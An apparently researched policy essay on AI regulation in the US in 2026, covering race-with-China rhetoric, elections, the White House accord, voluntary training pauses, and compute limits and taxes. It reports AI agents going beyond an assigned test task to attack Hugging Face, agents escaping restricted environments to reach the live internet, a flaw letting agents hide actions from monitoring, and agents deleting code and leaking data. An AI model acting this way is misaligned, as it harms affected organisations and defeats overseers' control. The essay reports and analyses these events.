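Transformer traces how American companies have used the race with China to win contracts and resist rules. In 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

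When the Trump administration asked for comments on its action plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times. It gave beating China as its reason for building data centres faster, relaxing copyright rules and getting the government to adopt more AI. In this case, adoption didn't create the story of a race with China, which OpenAI was using to argue for adoption.

People who want more restrictions have also invoked competition with China. Amodei has called for tighter controls on chip exports, warning that China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, by contrast, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Sacks says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

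Transformer isn't a neutral source. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, works to reduce catastrophic risks and has paid for some of the policy research that the article describes. The article is also based on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has called the idea of a US–China race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". However, most of the article's examples are public statements that readers can check.

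Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is really between American companies. If they are right, the American government could slow much of the race by limiting companies under its own control, and describing it as a race with China is dangerous mainly because it discourages the government from trying. Chinese developers are only months behind, though, so the United States could lose its lead during a long pause even if China never tried to race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh himself as finding it plausible that AI could one day let whoever leads keep that lead indefinitely.

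### People who want limits

Wider use of AI also gives more people a reason to demand safety. In a November 2026 NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both of whom had written state AI laws.

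Leading the Future had a higher success rate: at least 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many of them were in safe seats. The industry's largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in strongly Republican South Carolina (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, by late October, only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

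The industry did defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million in his favour, so his defeat doesn't show that the side with more money wins. His defeat may even have hurt the industry, since Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI's own employees protested.

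It is hard to say how much of this opposition came from adoption. Voters were angry about data centres, worried about jobs and alarmed by a series of AI-enabled hacks. The first two concerns would be smaller if AI had not been widely adopted. Some winning candidates also raised fears of human extinction, which don't depend on how widely AI is used.

Customers, insurers and foreign governments can also press for safety. An insurer could charge a hospital more for using a model that no independent expert had tested, and a foreign ministry could refuse to buy such a model. But most of them want a dependable product. The hospital's insurer cares whether Claude confuses two drugs but has no obvious interest in the size of Anthropic's next training run. A city that blocks a data centre does more to restrain frontier development, even if its residents only want to keep their electricity bills down.

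### The state laws and the White House accord

Supporters of regulation have won some laws since the defeat of SB 1047. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither state limits how powerful a model may be or how much compute a developer may use to train it.

The federal government has done less. In late September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. Each company agreed to

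1. monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems;
2. have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
3. hire an outside auditor;
4. set up an independent committee of its board to review the audits.

The accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). A company could meet all of these commitments while training larger models as fast as it can.

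The administration also has some power to compel AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them under existing law and expects to make executives testify. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* (2026) describes a report that the government increasingly relies on private companies to assess and control powerful AI. This reliance makes it harder for officials to overrule a developer that says its model is safe.

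People who want safety have been strong enough to win elections, disclosure laws and a promise of audits, but not a limit on frontier development. The strictest limits in 2026 were pauses that developers imposed on themselves. This doesn't show that most Americans, or even most AI users, oppose legal limits, because a minority can block a federal law. In practice, a law needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and usually the president's signature. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without those 60 votes. The industry therefore needs only 41 senators to block a bill, and may not need them while Trump can veto it.

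### What would happen without adoption?

Much of the resistance to limits predates wide adoption. American officials began to fear losing an AI race to China in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Many worried about military power, and some later expected AI to provide a decisive strategic advantage, a view that Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine". A government that believed this would refuse to slow down even if its country had no AI customers.

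Trump's opposition to regulation doesn't seem to depend on adoption either. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, when far fewer businesses used AI than do now. David Sacks defended the decision by citing DeepSeek's new model as evidence of how competitive the race was.

NDTV Profit reports that Americans' concerns about AI grew during 2026. If widespread use made people unwilling to accept limits, we might also have expected public support for limits to weaken as AI spread. Adoption may have slowed the growth in concern by giving some people tools they liked, but it didn't prevent it.

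I think adoption policy today most plausibly makes restraint harder through the export lobby and the stock market. Nvidia has more to lose from export controls when the government helps it find foreign customers, and investors have more to lose from a slowdown when they have paid for years of expected sales. Ordinary users could also make restraint harder if they start planning around models that don't exist yet. A hospital that closes its training programme for radiologists because it expects AI to read every scan by 2030 would have a strong reason to oppose a pause in 2028.

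## Can a government promote adoption while holding frontier development back?

Even if sales of AI help pay for frontier research, a government might let sales grow and limit the research directly. No government appears to have tried this. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some frontier work while they kept selling their models, so we can at least look at what happened in those cases.

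### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task in a test and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company slowed its training in response, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The table lists that pause and the ones that followed. A later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*, gives the date the first pause ended. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the shelved model, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covers Anthropic's delay.

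| Developer and date | What it held back | What it kept doing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and work on products |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Selling existing models |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Selling existing models; it also released GPT-6.1 Sol |
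| Anthropic, November to January | The initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and selling Claude |

OpenAI's customers would hardly have noticed the August pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued. The pause probably overlapped with the jump in revenue after the July launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion that month. OpenAI does not publish accounts that would show what happened to sales or usage during the 11 days in September.

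The September pause ended after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but it didn't announce this until 23 October.

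The day before that announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore decided for itself when training was safe enough to restart.

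### Why a few weeks prove little

Customers in August were buying models that OpenAI had already trained. A developer that permanently closed its research department would have about the same sales for the first few weeks, so these pauses couldn't have shown a loss of customers even if one was coming. OpenAI also released Astra in September, between the two pauses, which gave customers something new to buy.

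A halt costs more the longer it lasts. At the rate AI prices have fallen since 2024, the price of a given level of performance drops about 6 per cent in 11 days, 20 per cent in six weeks and 85 per cent in a year. A year-long halt would be especially hard on Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's six-week delay. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced it. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

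The June order against Claude Fable 5 did the reverse, stopping sales of the model while Anthropic's research continued. Evidently, either sales or research can continue for a few weeks while part of the other is stopped. A government that wanted to restrain frontier development would probably have to restrict research for years while sales continued.

### Will a company slow down alone?

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He changed his mind over the summer because AI was helping to build its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought more powerful agents behaving the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*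 quotes him as hoping to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
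3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed only to the first. After reading the company's prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

That was a little too strong. The prospectus itself mentioned a delay of more than a month in training a new model, which Anthropic decided on without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei also says Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

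But Mowshowitz seems right about anything much larger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks Congress for limits that would bind everyone. One limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic's own version of this rule requires a 14-day wait.

Outsiders also have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It still accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A government relying on voluntary restraint would have little more evidence than this.

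### Limits on training

The most direct way to hold back frontier development is a legal limit on the compute a developer may use for training. Developers could still earn as much as they liked by selling AI to hospitals and factories, but they couldn't spend the money on a training run above the limit.

Deciding what to limit is difficult. Final training runs use only a small share of research compute. If the law covered only those runs, developers could spend the rest on experiments, some of which would show how to train a better model with the same amount of compute in the final run. A limit on all research compute would prevent this, but it would give developers a reason to report research as running models for customers, and the same chips do both.

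Inspectors could count a developer's chips and read its electricity meters, but they would learn only how much compute it has. To see what the chips were doing, they would need internal records. Embedded evaluators could read such records, and METR has already done something similar at Anthropic, which let it review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. So outsiders can estimate the pace of development, at least when the developer is willing to let them.

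American controls on chip exports to China are the closest thing to a compute limit now in force. They have held back Chinese laboratories, but they can't target training alone, so they also leave fewer chips for Chinese hospitals and factories. A government that wanted its own developers to serve more customers couldn't impose such a crude limit on them.

Amodei's waiting rule is more selective, because the developer can sell a new model while its researchers wait to use it. Suppose the new model lets researchers work 20 per cent faster. During a 90-day wait, they would do 90 days of work instead of the equivalent of 108, a loss of 18 days. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, they would lose less than three. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 90 days of work during a 90-day wait. The rule would therefore slow research only a little at first, but much more if AI came to do most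 of the research.

It is also easy to break without anyone noticing. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety from its 14-day rule, and decides which projects count. Safety work, such as finding a better way to check a model's reasoning, may make the next model both safer and more capable.

Governments could also limit capability directly. Amodei wants to block the training or release of models that cross certain thresholds unless safety improves. In a memo published the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Either plan would leave existing models on sale. But somebody would have to measure a model's capability before it became dangerous, perhaps halfway through training. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted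 Axios article, reported no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### A tax on frontier training

A tax on research compute would let developers train whatever they liked but make each unit of compute more expensive. In Tullock's contest, two rivals competing for a $100 million market with *r* at 1 spend $50 million between them, however much compute costs. If a government taxed research compute at 50 per cent, the rivals would buy about $33 million of it and pay about $17 million in tax. The government could spend that revenue on teaching machinists to use AI.

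A successful adoption policy would gradually undo the tax's effect. If the market grew by half, to $150 million, the rivals would spend $75 million, of which $25 million would go to the government and $50 million would again buy compute. To hold research steady, the government would have to raise the tax as adoption spread.

Developers could avoid the tax by calling research something else or by training in a country without one. Some would pay it. A developer that wants AGI for its own sake might cut marketing or sell more shares before cutting research.

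David Sacks objects to Amodei's proposals because audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which big laboratories can afford and small ones can't. A tax could avoid this problem by exempting everyone below a high compute threshold.

No country appears to tax frontier training, but safety requirements can have a similar effect. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now requires adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it monitors, including inference in reinforcement learning. The company says that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring the same of every developer would make research more expensive, much as a tax would. The extra spending would buy some safety, but the law would raise less money than a tax to spend on machinists.

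### Attaching conditions to public money

A government can also put conditions on its own spending, which is easier than restraining companies. The Export-Import Bank could lend only for packages that use older or open-weight models, or only when the frontier developer involved agrees to admit outside evaluators. The bank could pay out the loan in instalments and stop if the developer broke that agreement.

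Developers that don't need the loan can ignore its conditions. Anthropic's sales in one quarter are about twice what the bank approves for all exports in a year. Conditions on export finance would keep a small amount of public money away from frontier research, but they would not slow research that private customers and investors pay for.

Conditions on chip licences would have more force, because companies can't lawfully export the chips without permission. The Commerce Department already attaches security and reporting conditions to licences for the Gulf. It could also require that the 300,000 chips agreed for Qatar be used only to run finished models. American companies will operate up to two thirds of them, so American officials could probably check compliance. But a developer that used chips in Qatar to serve customers would still free up its chips in America for training.

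Public spending on skills benefits frontier AI developers only indirectly and later, if graduates persuade their employers to buy AI. A government that accepts this can still expect to gain a good deal from adoption before much of the money reaches those developers.

A government could also limit vouchers to older or open-weight models. Auditors could easily check the invoices, but they couldn't check what firms did with the money they saved. A factory that pays $1,000 a month to have Claude sort its letters might use the voucher to have an open-weight model sort them instead, and spend the $1,000 it saved on having Claude write software. Anthropic would receive as much as before.

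Some governments already use parts of this approach for other reasons. China includes AI education in its AI Plus policy, and American export packages can contain small, specialised models. None seems to have chosen older models to slow frontier development.

### Agreements to go slower

Unlike limits on public money, an agreement between developers would address the pressure to match rivals. If every developer delayed its next model by three months, none would lose customers to a competitor that didn't wait.

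American competition law is an obstacle to holding frontier development back. In September, a class action accused four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The suit claims that the agreement may harm paying subscribers. That reasoning is plausible, whether or not the companies agreed to anything. If the leading developers all stop improving their products, customers wait longer for better models and have less reason to expect lower prices.

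AI companies can probably share some safety information legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that reassured companies about exchanging technical details of cyber threats. If the Justice Department followed that model, OpenAI might be able to tell Anthropic how its agents escaped. But the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether the two could agree on a release date or a pace of development. Current and former officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption, although Stanley Woodward, the head of the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

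A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid most of this problem, because the companies wouldn't be agreeing among themselves. But Congress would have to pass it, and opponents of AI regulation have so far needed only a minority of senators to prevent that.

Governments have agreed on even less. The United States and China are setting up a hotline for AI incidents, but it doesn't limit anyone's AI training. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed it. That principle is so general that it could permit almost any amount of training.

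A real limit on frontier development would be harder to check between countries than at home. A Chinese inspector who saw Anthropic's chips serving customers in the morning couldn't rule out that they would be training a new model by evening, and an American inspector at a data center in Inner Mongolia would have the same problem.

### If China doesn't take part

If American developers alone slow down, Chinese developers can catch up. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that long, and a halt of a year or two, the time he hopes to gain, would use up all of it.

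Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China's government were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei rejects the pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

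The lead may last longer than the arithmetic implies, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models. If half their progress came from copying, they would advance at half their usual speed once American developers stopped, and a six-month lead would last a year. Nobody knows the true proportion, and developers have less left to copy as they catch up.

Advocates of an adoption strategy can give a better reply, that they never valued the lead so highly. Ding argues that a country can become rich and powerful by using what others invent. Buyers in most markets where the United States wants to sell AI also don't need the most capable model. For example, an American supplier of customer-service software would lose little if China caught up next year.

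This reply justifies giving up a lead but not pausing development for long, because an exporter that stops improving its AI soon falls too far behind to compete. It also won't reassure someone who expects AGI to give its first owner control over everyone else, because strong sales of customer-service software wouldn't protect against that.

Amodei's own reason to stay ahead is that he thinks the leading company can pull others towards safer practices, because they want to attract the same staff. He admits that leading also speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this makes racing for the lead a bad idea, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. A government that cares more about adoption than about the lead might reasonably agree.

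### Preparing for accidents

Two RAND papers from 2026 suggest a middle course, in which a country tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, however good their safety devices are. Jackson expects the same of AI agents once they are working inside power grids and supply chains. Some agents have already deleted companies' code and leaked sensitive information.

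He thinks countries should therefore compete on net benefits, meaning what they gain from AI minus what they lose to accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gets advanced AI now, and each year it gains $100 billion and loses $40 billion to accidents. Another country gets it two years later and gains the same amount each year, but loses only $15 billion because it has prepared. The second country's total net benefit overtakes the first's in a little under seven years. The figures are invented, but they show how a country that gets advanced AI later could still benefit more overall.

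Jackson's policies fit an adoption strategy well because they concern how people use models more than how developers build them. A Deloitte survey he cites found that only one in five firms had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Helping the rest develop one would make adoption more valuable, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a larger model. Much of the money would go to trainers, auditors and power grid operators.

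In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to war. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. An opponent that reached AGI first would then find it harder to exploit the advantage.

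In the model by Abraham and colleagues, this makes second place more valuable. With the earlier figures of 0.2 for *q*, 10 for *A* and 4 for *B*, accelerating is worth 1.2 to a country. If preparation raises *B* to 7, that falls to 0.6, so the country has less reason to accelerate.

However, preparation can also lower *c*, the shared cost that makes countries cautious. If *c* was 3, neither country wanted to accelerate, but if better defences cut it to 0.5, each would accelerate for a gain of 0.6. Defences against ordinary accidents may do little about loss of control, in which case *c* would stay high and neither country would accelerate. But in Root's games, the United States and China could cooperate only once such risks had accumulated, so two countries that felt well protected might be less willing to agree on limits.
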